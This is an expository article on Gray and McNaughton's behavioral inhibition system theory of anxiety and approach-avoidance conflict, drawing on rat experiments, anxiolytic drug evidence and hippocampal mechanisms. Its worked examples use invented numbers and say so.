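# Gray and McNaughton's behavioral inhibition system and approach-avoidance conflict

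## Approach, avoidance and the third system

The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed the behavioral inhibition system (BIS) in the 1970s and revised the theory with Neil McNaughton in 2000. In the revised theory, the BIS is a brain system that detects when an animal has two strong goals it cannot pursue together, stops what the animal is doing, and keeps it alert and gathering information until one goal outweighs the other. A goal is an object or place together with the tendency to approach or avoid it, so both food and a cat count as goals for a rat. Gray and McNaughton place the core of the system in the septum and the hippocampus, two connected structures deep in the brain that they treat as one unit, the septo-hippocampal system. They identify activity in the BIS with anxiety, which they distinguish from fear more sharply than people do in everyday speech.

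Most of the research concerns approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same act or place may bring both something wanted and something feared. An animal faces this conflict when it can find food only in an open field where predators hunt. Psychologists were studying such conflicts in the laboratory well before Gray, and his early ideas drew a good deal on an experiment with rats in an alley.

### Miller's alley

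Neal Miller, an American experimental psychologist then at Yale, trained hungry rats to run down a short alley to food and then gave them an electric shock at the food. Coons (2014) recounts in *Neal E. Miller* that on later runs the rats went part of the way and stopped, and that they stopped farther from the food if the shock had been stronger. In an analysis published in 1944, Miller proposed that the rat has a tendency to approach the food, which grows as the rat gets nearer, and a tendency to avoid it, which also grows but more rapidly. Plotted against distance from the food, the two tendencies form sloping lines, or gradients. The tendency to approach is stronger until the rat gets close to the food, where the tendency to avoid becomes stronger.

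The usual explanation for the difference in slope is that the two drives have different origins. Hunger comes from the rat's own body, so it is present along the whole alley and grows only a little near the food. Fear of the shock depends on the sights and smells of the place where the shock came, which are strong only near the end. Other experiments of Miller's fit this account. Rats that he had shocked in the white half of a two-part box later showed fear there without any shock, and they learned to turn a small wheel that let them out. Miller and Arlo Myers found that hunger, unlike fear, could not become a learned drive.

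An example with invented numbers shows why the rat stops short of the food. Let *d* be the distance from the food, let the strength of approach be 10 − 0.5*d*, and let the strength of avoidance be 16 − 2*d*. At a distance of 6, approach is 7 and avoidance is 4, so the rat moves forward. At a distance of 2, approach is 9 and avoidance is 12, so it backs away. The two tendencies are equal at *d* = 4, and the rat hovers around that point because the stronger tendency pushes it back from either side. This happens because avoidance changes more steeply with distance than approach does. If approach were steeper, a rat just inside the crossing point would run to the food, and a rat just outside it would flee.

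Changing the lines moves the stopping point:

| Illustrative case | Approach | Avoidance | Stopping distance | Strength of each tendency there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 − 0.5*d* | 16 − 2*d* | 4 | 8 |
| Stronger shock | 10 − 0.5*d* | 19 − 2*d* | 6 | 7 |
| Hungrier rat | 11.5 − 0.5*d* | 16 − 2*d* | 3 | 10 |
| Drug that lowers avoidance by 3 | 10 − 0.5*d* | 13 − 2*d* | 2 | 9 |

A drug that lowers avoidance brings the rat closer to the food, but the last column shows that the rat is more afraid at its new stopping point than it was at the old one, because approach now carries it to where fear is stronger. Coons calls this a seeming paradox and notes that it agrees with Freud, whose ideas Miller was trying to test in animals. A drop of 6 or more in avoidance would take the rat all the way to the food.

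### Why two tendencies seemed too few

Corr and McNaughton (2012), in *Neuroscience and Approach/Avoidance Personality Traits*, use Miller's two gradients to explain why a rat in the alley typically starts confidently, slows as avoidance catches up with approach, and then stops. Subtracting one tendency from the other would produce this whole sequence, so it doesn't require a third system.

In a 1966 textbook, the ethologist Robert Hinde described rats that hesitated at some distance from the goal and groomed their fur or cleaned their paws. Ethologists call such out-of-place acts displacement behavior. A balance between approach and avoidance could explain why a rat stands still or wavers, but grooming is harder to explain this way because it serves neither eating nor escape. In *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*, McNaughton (2011) treats Hinde's observation as an early sign of a further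 system with its own behavior.

Miller also gave his rats sodium amylobarbitone, a barbiturate that doctors of the time commonly prescribed for anxiety. The drug changed where the rats stopped and what they did there, shifting the balance between approach and avoidance without abolishing either. McNaughton reads this in retrospect as early evidence of a distinct conflict system, because a drug that leaves both drives in place but changes the outcome when they meet may be acting on something that operates only when they conflict. The result can also be explained without a third system. In the last row of the table, lowering avoidance produces the same shift with only two gradients. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to look at avoidance when nothing opposes it. If the drug weakens fear in general, it should weaken avoidance there too.

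That test requires a distinction that learning theorists mostly ignored before the early 1960s. In *active avoidance*, an animal avoids harm by performing an act, such as leaving a dangerous compartment before the shock arrives. In *passive avoidance*, it avoids harm by withholding an act, such as stepping down onto an electrified floor or taking food that comes with a shock. Passive avoidance usually involves conflict, because the animal also has a reason to perform the act it must withhold. There is hardly any conflict in the simplest form of active avoidance, where one compartment is always dangerous and the other is always safe.

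Anxiolytics are drugs that reduce anxiety in patients. *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs*, an appendix to Gray and McNaughton's 2000 book, requires an anxiolytic to have succeeded in more than one double-blind, placebo-controlled trial on people with generalized anxiety. The drugs Gray and McNaughton accept fall into two families. The older drugs, which are alcohol, the barbiturates and the benzodiazepines, act on receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Buspirone and several newer drugs act on a serotonin receptor, 5-HT1A. In the animal experiments they reviewed, the older drugs left simple active avoidance intact but impaired passive avoidance, so drugged animals performed the punished act more often than undrugged ones.

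A 1977 experiment by Waddington and Olley, reported in the same appendix, shows the contrast within one apparatus. A rat sat on a raised platform above an electrified grid and had to learn not to step down. In one version, the experimenters removed the rat as soon as it felt the shock. In the other, they left the shock on until the rat climbed back to the platform. The benzodiazepine chlordiazepoxide made rats step down more in the version that required only restraint, but had no effect in the version that allowed escape. The two versions are not perfectly matched, since a rat that must find its own way back may receive more shock, but the result counts against the view that the drug simply reduces fear.

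Rasmussen (2006), in *"Behavior-Releasing" Effects of Drugs*, disputes the inference to a conflict system, arguing that researchers who invoke anxiety or the BIS to explain why a drug releases punished behavior have named the effect without giving a mechanism. The drug might make the animal less sensitive to the aversive event, or more sensitive to the food. Spared active avoidance counts against a general loss of sensitivity to shock, as does the finding that anxiolytics do not raise the current at which a rat flinches. The objection still has some force for the newer drugs, because those that act on 5-HT1A receptors have impaired active avoidance in some experiments with shock. Gray and McNaughton have to treat this impairment as a side effect.

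### The three systems

The revised theory has three systems. The behavioral approach system (BAS) moves an animal toward things it wants, and Gray linked it to hope and the pleasure of anticipation. The fight-flight-freeze system (FFFS) gets an animal away from danger and produces fear. The behavioral inhibition system (BIS) responds when these two systems, or two goals within either one, conflict. It produces anxiety, interrupts ongoing behavior and prompts *risk assessment*, the cautious scanning, sniffing and partial approach by which an animal finds out how dangerous a place is.

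The behavioral inhibition system (BIS) is only one source of reduced behavior, although its name may suggest otherwise. When approach is much stronger or much weaker than avoidance, the weaker tendency still subtracts from the stronger, and the animal slows down. Corr and McNaughton point out that anxiolytic drugs do not undo this subtraction. They attribute to the BIS only the extra suppression that appears when both tendencies are strong and nearly equal.

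### From 1967 to the third edition

In early papers of 1967 and 1970, Gray argued that one physiological system handles the effects of both punishment and missing an expected reward, and that barbiturates counteract it. There was evidence that animals respond to the absence of an expected reward. In a classic experiment by Amsel and Roussel, rats ran through two alleys in a row and sometimes found no food at the end of the first. They ran faster down the second alley when the first had been empty than when it had held food. Later work showed that they also ran faster than rats that had never found food in the first alley, so the extra speed came from the broken expectation rather than the mere absence of food.

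Gray limited his claim to passive avoidance from the start, and by 1970 he had noticed that barbiturates and hippocampal damage change behavior in very similar ways. McNaughton notes that the evidence for these ideas came from one drug and a handful of behaviors. Gray spent the next decade gathering more evidence, including a large review of drug effects in 1977, and set out the full theory in 1982 in *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety*. In that theory, the hippocampus is a comparator, which checks what is happening against what the animal expected.

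Research on natural defensive behavior then challenged the theory. Robert and Caroline Blanchard let rats live in a burrow system and introduced a cat. They found one set of behaviors when the cat was present and another when it might be present, and anxiolytic drugs affected only the latter. McNaughton used this result to define fear and anxiety by their evolutionary function, with fear covering the reactions that evolved to take an animal away from danger and anxiety covering those that evolved to let it approach danger with care. An animal has no reason to approach danger unless it also wants something there, so anxiety under this definition involves a conflict between approach and avoidance.

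Gray and McNaughton built the second edition of the book, published in 2000, around this idea. The change to the BIS was a change in what sets it off. Pickering and Corr (2008), in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, set out the inputs of each system before and after:

| System | Classic theory, to 2000 | Revised theory, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| BAS | Signals of reward, and signals that an expected punishment will not come | All attractive stimuli, learned or innate |
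| FFFS (earlier the fight-flight system) | Innately painful stimuli | All aversive stimuli, learned or innate |
| BIS | Signals of punishment, signals of non-reward, extreme novelty, very intense stimuli, innate fear stimuli such as snakes | Conflict between goals |

In the classic theory, a tone that a rat has learned to associate with a coming shock activates the BIS because it signals punishment. In the revised theory, the tone activates the FFFS, and the BIS becomes active too only if the rat would lose something by leaving or stopping, such as food it is working for. Novelty alone no longer activates the BIS either, though a strange object can still create a conflict between exploring it and avoiding possible harm.

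Corr and McNaughton describe the 1982 theory's inputs to the behavioral inhibition system as an ad hoc list and consider the single principle that replaced them an improvement. The principle also explains much of the older evidence. In many of the experiments behind the classic theory, the animals were working for a reward when the warning signal came on, so the signal put them in conflict. Because both versions can explain these results, the experiments cannot support the new version over the old. The two versions make different predictions only when threat or conflict is present without the other, such as when an animal faces a clear danger but has an open exit. Pickering and Corr warn that some hypotheses drawn from the revised theory are the opposite of those drawn from the classic one, and that knowledge of the 1982 version is no longer a safe guide.

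In 2004 McNaughton and Philip Corr arranged the defensive part of the theory along two dimensions. *Defensive direction* is whether an animal is leaving danger, under the control of the FFFS, or approaching it, under the control of the BIS. *Defensive distance* is how close a threat seems to the animal, which varies by degree. At the same physical distance, a more dangerous predator seems closer, and a fearful individual perceives a given threat as closer than a calm one does. McNaughton and Corr matched short defensive distances to lower and evolutionarily older brain regions and long distances to higher ones, in two parallel columns. This made the BIS a system spread over several levels of the brain, with the septo-hippocampal system as one important part.

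The third edition of *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety* followed in 2024. It keeps the core concepts, adds a chapter that joins the hippocampal account of anxiety to accounts centered on the prefrontal cortex, and extensively reworks the chapter on personality.

From 1970 on, Gray used a theory of passing brain states to explain lasting differences between people. If two people consistently behave differently in the same circumstances over the years, something stable in them must differ. Gray proposed that it was how strongly each system responds to its inputs, and psychologists call the resulting theory reinforcement sensitivity theory (RST). Hans Eysenck had already described personality with two dimensions, extraversion and neuroticism. Gray rotated these by about 30 degrees to obtain sensitivity to punishment, which he called anxiety and assigned to the BIS, and sensitivity to reward, which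 he called impulsivity and assigned to the BAS. Other researchers wrote questionnaires to measure these traits, including the BIS/BAS scales that Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994, six years before the theory was revised. In the revised theory, sensitivity to punishment belongs partly to the FFFS and partly to the BIS, so a high score on an older "BIS" scale may reflect fear, anxiety or a mixture of both. New questionnaire items alone would not fully solve this problem. In simulations that Pickering and Corr describe, the average output of the BIS depended on the sensitivity of all three systems. This makes sense because the other two systems activate the BIS, so a person with strong appetites and strong fears will often be in conflict, even with an ordinary BIS. McNaughton and Corr (2014) argue in *Approach, avoidance, and their conflict* that statistics cannot settle the matter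 either. Factor analysis, the standard method for finding traits in questionnaire answers, shows how many dimensions the answers have but does not determine where the axes should lie. McNaughton and Corr want to fix the axes using a biological measure of sensitivity to conflict that anxiolytic drugs change.

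## What counts as goal conflict

An experimenter has to know which situations produce conflict before measuring how sensitive someone is to it. In Gray and McNaughton's theory, which situations do so depends on what they mean by a goal.

### Goals, stimuli and movements

In *Electrical activity of the septo-hippocampal system and behaviour*, another appendix to their 2000 book, Gray and McNaughton distinguish a goal from both a stimulus and a response. Stimuli fix where a goal is in space or time, but they can change while the goal stays the same. Responses are ways of reaching the goal, and many different ones will work. A hungry rat that expects food at the end of an alley keeps the same goal if someone repaints the walls, or if it has to swim instead of run. After a large meal, the rat no longer has that goal, even though the alley and the food haven't changed.

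Gray and McNaughton use the term "goal" partly because of recordings from the hippocampus, where the same class of cell can seem to respond to a stimulus in one experiment and to accompany a movement in another. The term covers both. It also suits cases that are hard to describe by stimuli alone. When a thirsty rat faces an electrified water spout, the spout is the only object to avoid, and no second object draws the rat away from it. Gray and McNaughton count approaching the spout and avoiding it as two goals. In a task with two levers, they count the left lever and the right lever as the goals.

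Gray and McNaughton use "goal" mostly in its everyday sense, and they insist that the animal, not the experimenter, defines the goal. This makes goals hard to observe. A rat that runs out of a compartment where it receives shocks is at first avoiding danger. Once the run is well practiced, it may look the same to an observer, but Corr and McNaughton argue that the rat is now approaching safety and that control has passed from the fight-flight-freeze system (FFFS) to the behavioral approach system (BAS).

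Conflict between goals also differs from conflict between movements. A rat that could press a lever with either paw has two incompatible movements but only one goal, and it can choose between the movements without the BIS. Corr and McNaughton describe parallel brain systems for selecting movements, actions and goals, and argue that choosing one action suppresses its rivals through a mechanism separate from the one that inhibits goals. In *Frontal localisation of a theory-based anxiety disorder biomarker*, Shadli, Russell and colleagues apply this distinction to people who have to cancel a response at the last moment. They attribute the cancelling itself to fast circuits in the frontal cortex, and propose that the BIS also weakens the goal behind the response.

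### Strong, incompatible and balanced

Two goals count as conflicting, and activate the BIS, when the animal cannot pursue both, both tendencies are strong, and neither clearly outweighs the other. If one goal is much stronger, the animal pursues it. If both are weak, the animal may waver, but this does not activate the BIS. For this last claim, Corr and McNaughton cite a 1994 experiment by Okaichi and Okaichi, which they take to show that hippocampal damage does not affect behavior in a conflict when the rewards and punishments are small. They attribute this to a lack of emotional involvement.

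The requirement of strength is hard to meet in research on people, because ethics committees do not allow frightening stakes and most budgets do not allow large ones. One group recruited participants through a student job agency, reasoning that people looking for casual work at about the minimum wage would care about gaining or losing ten cents. Shadli and colleagues doubt that a typical psychiatric patient would care about that amount.

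### A formula for speed

Corr and McNaughton give an equation for how fast someone responds when the response may bring both gain and loss:

speed = *k*(*Aa* − *Rr*) / (*Aa* + *Rr*)

Here *a* is the total value that attracts the person to the response, and *r* is the total value that repels them from it. Each total includes the money at stake and a small intrinsic value, because people respond somewhat even for no money and responding takes some effort. *A* and *R* are the person's sensitivities to attraction and repulsion, and *k* is a nominal maximum speed. Corr and McNaughton derived the equation from earlier work on how fast pigeons respond for rewards of different value.

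They fitted it to data from *An economic perspective on the Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory of personality* (Hall, Chong and colleagues, 2011). Participants moved a computer mouse to a target. In the first phase they started with nothing, and each response carried an equal chance of winning or losing money. They knew the amounts, which stayed fixed for a block of trials and then changed. In the second phase they started with a sum of money, and a response could either prevent a loss or prevent a gain. Averaging the two phases removed the effect of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

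The equation accounted for 98% of the variance in the averaged speeds and, on average, 89% of the variance in individual participants' speeds (range 58% to 96%). Sensitivity to attraction was always greater than sensitivity to repulsion, by a factor of 1.7 to 5.4. Only this ratio could be estimated from the experiment, because doubling both *A* and *R* leaves the predicted speed unchanged.

Hall and colleagues' participants responded at speeds that depended on the absolute amounts of money as well as on the difference between them, so simple subtraction would not fit these data. The formula does predict this pattern. Suppose that *A* is 2 and *R* is 1, and leave the intrinsic values aside. With $2 for responding and $1 against, the predicted speed is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6 of the maximum. With $8 for and $7 against, the difference is still $1, but the predicted speed falls to (16 − 7)/(16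 + 7), or about 0.39.

The equation fits well without a term for a third system. Corr and McNaughton reply that the stakes in this experiment were too small to produce clear conflict effects. Their reply is consistent with their definition, but they could say the same about any experiment in which conflict failed to appear, so the experiment needs to be repeated with stakes that people care about.

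Subtraction also leaves out arousal. In a 1969 model by Gray and P. T. Smith, which McNaughton and Corr follow, the difference between approach and avoidance determines what the animal chooses, and their sum determines how aroused it is. A mild punishment can therefore make an animal less likely to choose an act but more vigorous in performing it. The equation for speed cannot reproduce this effect, because increasing *r* always slows the response. When both tendencies are strong and equal, the animal is unlikely to do either thing but is highly aroused, whereas subtraction alone would predict that it is as calm as an animal with neither tendency.

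Some invented numbers show why neither the difference nor the sum is enough to identify a conflict:

| Illustrative case | Approach | Avoidance | Difference (choice) | Sum (arousal) | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial stakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| One goal dominant | 14 | 2 | 12 | 16 | No |
| Strong and balanced | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | Yes |

The trivial case has the same difference between approach and avoidance tendencies as the real conflict, and the one-sided case has the same sum. A brain system that detects conflict would therefore have to combine the difference and the sum. The verbal definition doesn't specify how strong or how nearly equal the tendencies must be.

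### Leaving danger and entering it

Fear and anxiety differ in defensive direction, meaning whether the animal is leaving danger or approaching it. McNaughton classes freezing, fighting and fleeing as fear. Anxiety includes risk assessment and *defensive quiescence*, a stillness that looks much like freezing but involves a different posture. Holding back from a dangerous place also counts as anxiety when the animal has a reason to go in.

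Corr (2013), in *Approach and Avoidance Behavior*, gives the example of a patient in a dentist's chair who wants to escape the pain but also wants the tooth repaired. The patient is anxious because both goals are active. Someone who runs from an aggressive dog is afraid rather than anxious, because they have no wish to approach it. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the harm is certain. Miller's rats, for example, had already experienced both the food and the shock, and McNaughton counts their hesitation as a standard case of anxiety.

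Diagnostic manuals have listed panic disorder and simple phobias among the anxiety disorders, but Corr and McNaughton class both as disorders of fear. They reserve "anxiety" for conditions such as social anxiety and agoraphobia, in which people dread situations that they also have reasons to enter.

### Three kinds of conflict

A thirsty rat at an electrified spout is in approach-avoidance conflict. Gray and McNaughton's definition of goal conflict also includes conflicts between two attractive goals and between two unpleasant ones.

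An *avoidance-avoidance* conflict arises in a box with two compartments that are alternately dangerous. When a warning signal comes on, the rat has to leave its compartment and enter the one where it last received a shock. In *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs*, Gray and McNaughton reason that a drug that weakens passive avoidance should improve performance by making the rat less reluctant to go back. Anxiolytics do improve performance, whereas a drug that simply reduced fear of shock would be expected to make rats worse at avoiding it.

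In an *approach-approach* conflict, both goals are attractive. For example, a rat that has found food at each of two levers may have to work out which one delivers food now. Gray and McNaughton extended the definition of goal conflict to such cases because anxiolytics impair performance on several tasks that seem to test memory and have no obvious unpleasant element. In their view, these tasks all require the animal to hold back a response that is tempting but currently wrong.

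This extension makes the link with anxiety harder to justify. A rat choosing between two sources of food is not approaching danger, so defensive direction does not apply. One way to restore the link is to treat the food the rat gives up as a loss, since missing an expected reward has many of the effects of punishment. But almost every choice means giving something up, so the definition would have to rely on its requirement that the goals be strong and balanced to exclude ordinary choices.

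### Hard cases

Withholding an expected reward is the best test of the definition, because the same disappointment can occur with or without a conflict. The rats in the double runway that sped up after finding the first goal box empty had no reason to hold back from the second alley, where there was always food. Anxiolytics do not change this increase in speed. Soubrié and colleagues reported in 1978 that thirsty rats drank more from a full bottle after finding it empty for a while, and anxiolytics did not change that either.

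The drugs do have an effect when the experimenter stops rewarding a response that used to bring food: undrugged animals gradually give up, while drugged animals persist for longer. Gray and McNaughton regard conflict as virtually guaranteed here, because the response that once earned food now leads to disappointment. If the drugs merely dulled disappointment, they should also have reduced the extra running in the double runway. However, the evidence comes from the older anxiolytics, and in 2000 Gray and McNaughton knew of no test of the newer ones on this task.

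In a 1970 experiment, Robert and Caroline Blanchard shocked female rats through objects that were either easy or hard to tell apart from their surroundings. Both groups quickly learned to avoid the shocks. Rats in the easy condition kept away from the object and otherwise behaved normally, while those in the hard condition moved about less and were later slow to enter the chamber.

Under the experimenter's rules, both groups had the same task, which was to avoid the shock by not touching something. Gray and McNaughton argue that the rats perceived two different situations. A rat that knows which object is dangerous can stay away from it and lose nothing, unless it also has a reason to approach, such as thirst when the object is an electrified spout. If the danger could be anywhere, exploring the chamber and avoiding the shock become incompatible. This argument is consistent with a 1996 experiment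 by Melia and colleagues, in which anxiolytics affected fear of a general setting much more than fear of a particular signal. However, a rat that cannot locate the danger is also uncertain, so these results could reflect uncertainty instead of conflict.

The step-down experiment of Waddington and Olley is harder to interpret. Chlordiazepoxide had no effect in the version that allowed escape, and Gray and McNaughton conclude that the FFFS controlled behavior there, because the rats could solve the problem by climbing back to the platform. But in both versions the rats should have had a reason to step down, presumably curiosity, and a wish to avoid the floor. The definition holds only if having to escape made avoidance so much stronger than curiosity that the two were no longer balanced. That may be right, but the only evidence for it is the absence of a drug effect, which is the result the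 definition has to explain.

### Is the definition circular?

An animal can nearly always do more than one thing, so a theorist who already knows the drug results can find a conflict in almost any task. For example, rats hoard less food after benzodiazepines or buspirone. The drugs may simply make food taste better, so that the rats eat it on the spot. Gray and McNaughton offer another explanation, that hoarding requires the rat to inhibit eating and the drugs weaken that inhibition. They add that this holds only if eating and hoarding can be presumed to conflict, and they give no separate evidence of such a conflict.

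Corr concedes that the 1982 theory came close to tautology, because it defined the inputs of the BIS by the reactions that anti-anxiety drugs changed. He thinks the newer drugs reduced the problem, because they too acted on the septo-hippocampal system. This tested the theory, since the newer drugs were classed as anti-anxiety drugs because they helped patients, and they could have acted elsewhere.

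The newer drugs have given the theory less support in behavioral experiments. Those that act on 5-HT1A receptors often fail to increase punished responding in operant chambers, where animals press a lever for food. In these tests the same response brings both food and shock, which is about as clear a conflict as an experimenter can arrange. Gray and McNaughton maintain that they can resolve all the discrepancies that matter to the theory, for instance by citing side effects or the difference between single and repeated doses. Each explanation may be correct, but together they make it hard to say in advance which result would count against the theory.

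Rasmussen raises a related problem: researchers use "punishment" and "conflict" interchangeably for two kinds of procedure. In a punishment procedure, the experimenter establishes a rate of responding, adds a shock, and measures how far the rate falls. In what she calls a conflict procedure, the experimenter punishes nothing and relies on the animal's existing inclinations. In the light-dark box, for example, rodents tend to stay in the dark half rather than the bright half. Some drugs that act on serotonin have strong effects in the light-dark box but only moderate or inconsistent effects on punished responding. Rasmussen takes such differences as a hint that two behavioral processes are at work. If so, using the single term "goal conflict" for both may obscure an important difference.

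To answer the charge of circularity, researchers have to establish how much conflict a task contains before giving a drug. Corr recommends measuring simple approach and simple avoidance first, then looking for any inhibition beyond what the two would produce together. He also warns against assuming, without checking, that people find a stimulus attractive or aversive, since some people approach what others avoid.

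One way to separate conflict from fear is to compare three conditions, in which approach dominates, the two tendencies balance, and avoidance dominates. Fear should rise steadily from the first condition to the last, while conflict should peak in the middle. Shadli and colleagues use this design to look for a brain rhythm that is stronger in the middle condition than in the average of the other two. Because the task determines where conflict should peak, the prediction fails if the rhythm is not stronger there.

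The design works only if the middle condition is balanced, and equal sums of money do not guarantee that. If attraction has 1.7 to 5.4 times the weight of repulsion, as in Hall and colleagues' data, a chance of gaining ten cents should outweigh an equal chance of losing ten. Loss aversion has the opposite effect, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel out for a given person. An experimenter would do better to find each participant's point of indifference first.

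Shadli and colleagues come closer to this with a task in which people start to respond and sometimes receive a late signal to stop. In the middle condition, the signal comes at a delay where people manage to stop about half the time, so their own behavior determines the balance between going and stopping. But stopping half the time may mean only that the processes for going and stopping take about equally long. It would take further evidence to show that the goals behind them are equally strong.

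## How the system stops behavior and settles the conflict

In Gray's 1982 theory, when a threat appeared or events did not match what the animal expected, the hippocampus interrupted behavior so that the animal could gather information. In the second edition of *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety*, Gray and McNaughton still treated the hippocampus as a comparator but changed what it compares. In their version, every input to the hippocampus represents a goal, and the hippocampus detects whether a second strong goal is active alongside the first. If so, it sends out a signal that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and it repeats the signal until one goal is strong enough to control behavior.

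### The comparator and its two modes

The brain areas that prepare an act, such as approaching food or leaving a compartment, also send the hippocampus a copy of what they have prepared. Some evidence for this comes from learned blinking. An animal can learn to close its third eyelid at a signal that comes before something irritates its eye, and a small nucleus in the cerebellum produces the learned response. *Dissecting the septo-hippocampal syndrome*, another appendix to the 2000 book, describes hippocampal activity that follows the course of the learned blink, not of the signal or the irritant. This activity disappears after damage to the cerebellar nucleus, which should not happen if the hippocampus were simply analyzing the signal. A blink is a very simple act, though, so applying this result to a rat that wants food and fears a cat requires a further inference.

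While only one goal is strong, the hippocampus is in what Gray and McNaughton call "just checking mode". When a conflicting goal also becomes active, the hippocampus enters "control mode". The processing is the same in both modes: the hippocampus continuously adds up its inputs and produces output only when their total passes a threshold. Single-cell recordings are consistent with this, because they suggest that the hippocampal formation has a series of stages, with gates that control whether information passes from one stage to the next.

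The hippocampus only has to detect that several goals are active, and the details of each goal can stay in the areas that sent the copies. Gray and McNaughton can therefore use the same mechanism for a rat that wants food but smells a cat and for a rat choosing between two levers. This also fits their view of recordings from the hippocampus. They argue that no other brain area could determine the animal's location from hippocampal output alone, which would be a serious flaw in a map but not in a signal that only indicates that there is more than one goal.

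However, a plain sum doesn't distinguish a one-sided case from a balanced one, since strengths of 14 and 2 give the same total as 8 and 8. For the threshold to separate these cases, the copies would have to reach the hippocampus in some compressed form. For example, if no single goal could contribute more than 8, the one-sided case would total 10 and the balanced case 16, so only the balanced case would cross a threshold of 12 and register as a conflict.

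### A bias toward the negative

The hippocampus sends its output back to the areas whose activity caused the conflict, where it increases the weight of negative associations, such as the memory of a shock or of a lever that stopped delivering food. In *Mechanisms of comorbidity, continuity, and discontinuity in anxiety-related disorders*, McNaughton and Corr (2016) describe this as the BIS increasing activity in the fight-flight-freeze system (FFFS) while leaving activity in the behavioral approach system (BAS) unchanged. A hungry rat in conflict stays just as hungry, but the danger matters more to it. McNaughton and Corr suggest that if a conflict lasts a long time, depression may lower approach itself, so that the animal gives up a goal it cannot reach.

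The bias favors avoidance but doesn't guarantee it. The hippocampus sends the same general signal whatever the goals are, and the signal's effect depends on the areas that receive it. If a goal has few negative associations, the signal has little to amplify.

If one round of bias doesn't settle the conflict, the copies of the goals push the hippocampus over its threshold again, and it adds more bias. Gray and McNaughton call this recursive. It ends when one goal is far enough ahead of the other to take control of movement. The bias also affects the associations the animal is forming at the time, so a conflict settled by withdrawal should make the animal more likely to withdraw next time.

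This lasting effect is the basis of their account of memory. Gray and McNaughton argue that the hippocampus weakens the associations an animal should discard, whereas most theories hold that it strengthens the ones the animal keeps. In one experiment, animals learned to blink at one of two signals, and the experimenters then swapped the signals' meanings. Animals with hippocampal damage learned to blink at the other signal as well as undamaged animals did, but they kept blinking at the old one. Simple conditioning in the cerebellum could produce the new response without the hippocampus, so the damaged animals lacked a way to suppress the old response.

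People with hippocampal damage make a similar kind of error. On memory tests, more of their wrong answers than expected would have been right under slightly different circumstances. A failure to eliminate competing answers would produce this pattern, but faster forgetting would not. The account can also be tested, because it implies that damage should impair performance only on tasks where healthy subjects overcome interference.

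### An illustrative loop

Invented numbers can illustrate how repeated bias can settle a conflict. Suppose approach has a strength of 10 and avoidance a strength of 9, and both count as strong. Suppose also that the goals conflict whenever their strengths differ by less than 20 percent of the larger value, and that each cycle multiplies avoidance by 1.1. The sum of the two strengths represents arousal, as in Gray and Smith's 1969 model.

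| Cycles completed | Approach | Avoidance | Gap as share of larger value | Arousal (sum) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 10% | 19.0 | Conflict |
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% | 19.9 | Conflict |
| 2 | 10 | 10.9 | 8% | 20.9 | Conflict |
| 3 | 10 | 12.0 | 17% | 22.0 | Conflict |
| 4 | 10 | 13.2 | 24% | 23.2 | Avoidance wins |

The first cycle brings the two goals closer in strength because avoidance started out weaker. Avoidance then becomes stronger than approach, and after four cycles it wins with a strength of about 13.2. Approach has not changed, but arousal has risen throughout.

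Suppose that after the second cycle the rat sniffs the ground and finds that the cat's scent is old. If this cuts avoidance to 4, the gap becomes 6, or 60 percent of the larger value. The conflict ends, and the rat goes on toward the food. If the scent had cut avoidance only to 8.5, the conflict would continue, delaying the rat's withdrawal until avoidance won after five more cycles.

In this version of the loop, the bias always pushes toward avoidance, so approach can never win a conflict unless new information arrives. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting values. With avoidance at 7.9 there is no conflict and the rat approaches at once, but with avoidance at 8.1 it withdraws after five cycles. The cutoff is this sharp because the example uses a fixed limit of 20 percent and no random variation. The direction of the result agrees with McNaughton and Corr (2018), who in *Survival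 circuits and risk assessment* expect a conflict to end usually in withdrawal, but in approach if the animal establishes that it is safe.

The same bias can also settle a choice between two attractive goals. Suppose that two levers each have an attraction of 10, but the left has negative associations worth 2 and the right has ones worth 1. The net values are 8 and 9, close enough to conflict under the same rule. If each cycle multiplies the negative values by 1.1, the left lever is worth about 6.5 after six cycles and the right about 8.2, so the rat presses the right one. Here the bias leads to approach because it lowers the value of the lever with the worse history more.

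### What happens while the conflict lasts

Once the BIS is active, approach and avoidance both stop controlling behavior, and the animal typically becomes still. Although the BIS increases the activity of the avoidance system, it holds back the act that this activity would normally produce. In McNaughton and Corr's 2014 account, risk assessment and displacement behavior replace both suppressed acts.

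The BIS also interrupts panic. The periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, controls the most urgent forms of escape, and electrical stimulation there can make an animal flee so blindly that it runs into obstacles instead of jumping over them. Fleeing this way would endanger an animal that needs to creep past a threat. McNaughton and Corr propose that the BIS blocks the output of the periaqueductal grey, and that some people have panic attacks as they relax because the block lifts when anxiety falls. The prefrontal cortex also connects directly to the periaqueductal grey, so a person who judges a complicated threat to be close may panic despite the block.

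Arousal is a separate output, so the heart can race while the animal stands still. Higher levels of the defensive system suppress the behavior that lower levels would produce, but they don't suppress the lower levels' other effects. In the loop above, arousal rises only because avoidance rises, but McNaughton and Corr say the BIS also raises arousal itself.

Attention widens too, outward to the surroundings and inward to memory. Risk assessment then brings in information that the animal could not get by standing still and looking. Its form depends on defensive distance. When a threat is near, a rat may crouch and sniff or stretch its body toward the danger, and when the threat is less immediate it may rear on its hind legs. If the threat is very close, defensive quiescence replaces these movements. If it is remote, risk assessment is mostly internal and consists of planning and searching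 memory.

In Gray and McNaughton's account, the hippocampus starts exploration, through an additional output, only while repeated bias fails to settle the conflict. The new information keeps the animal from getting stuck. Gray and McNaughton presume that the hippocampus can direct a similar search through memory, particularly during sleep, and they suggest that the nearest equivalent in people is rumination.

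By 2018, McNaughton and Corr had become more doubtful about this comparison. A person who works through a difficult decision may recall something useful, but worry often adds no information from memory or the world, and it may not settle anything. They therefore suggest that worry may not be risk assessment at all. In the loop, a person who worries this way would have the repeated negative bias without the information that could reduce avoidance.

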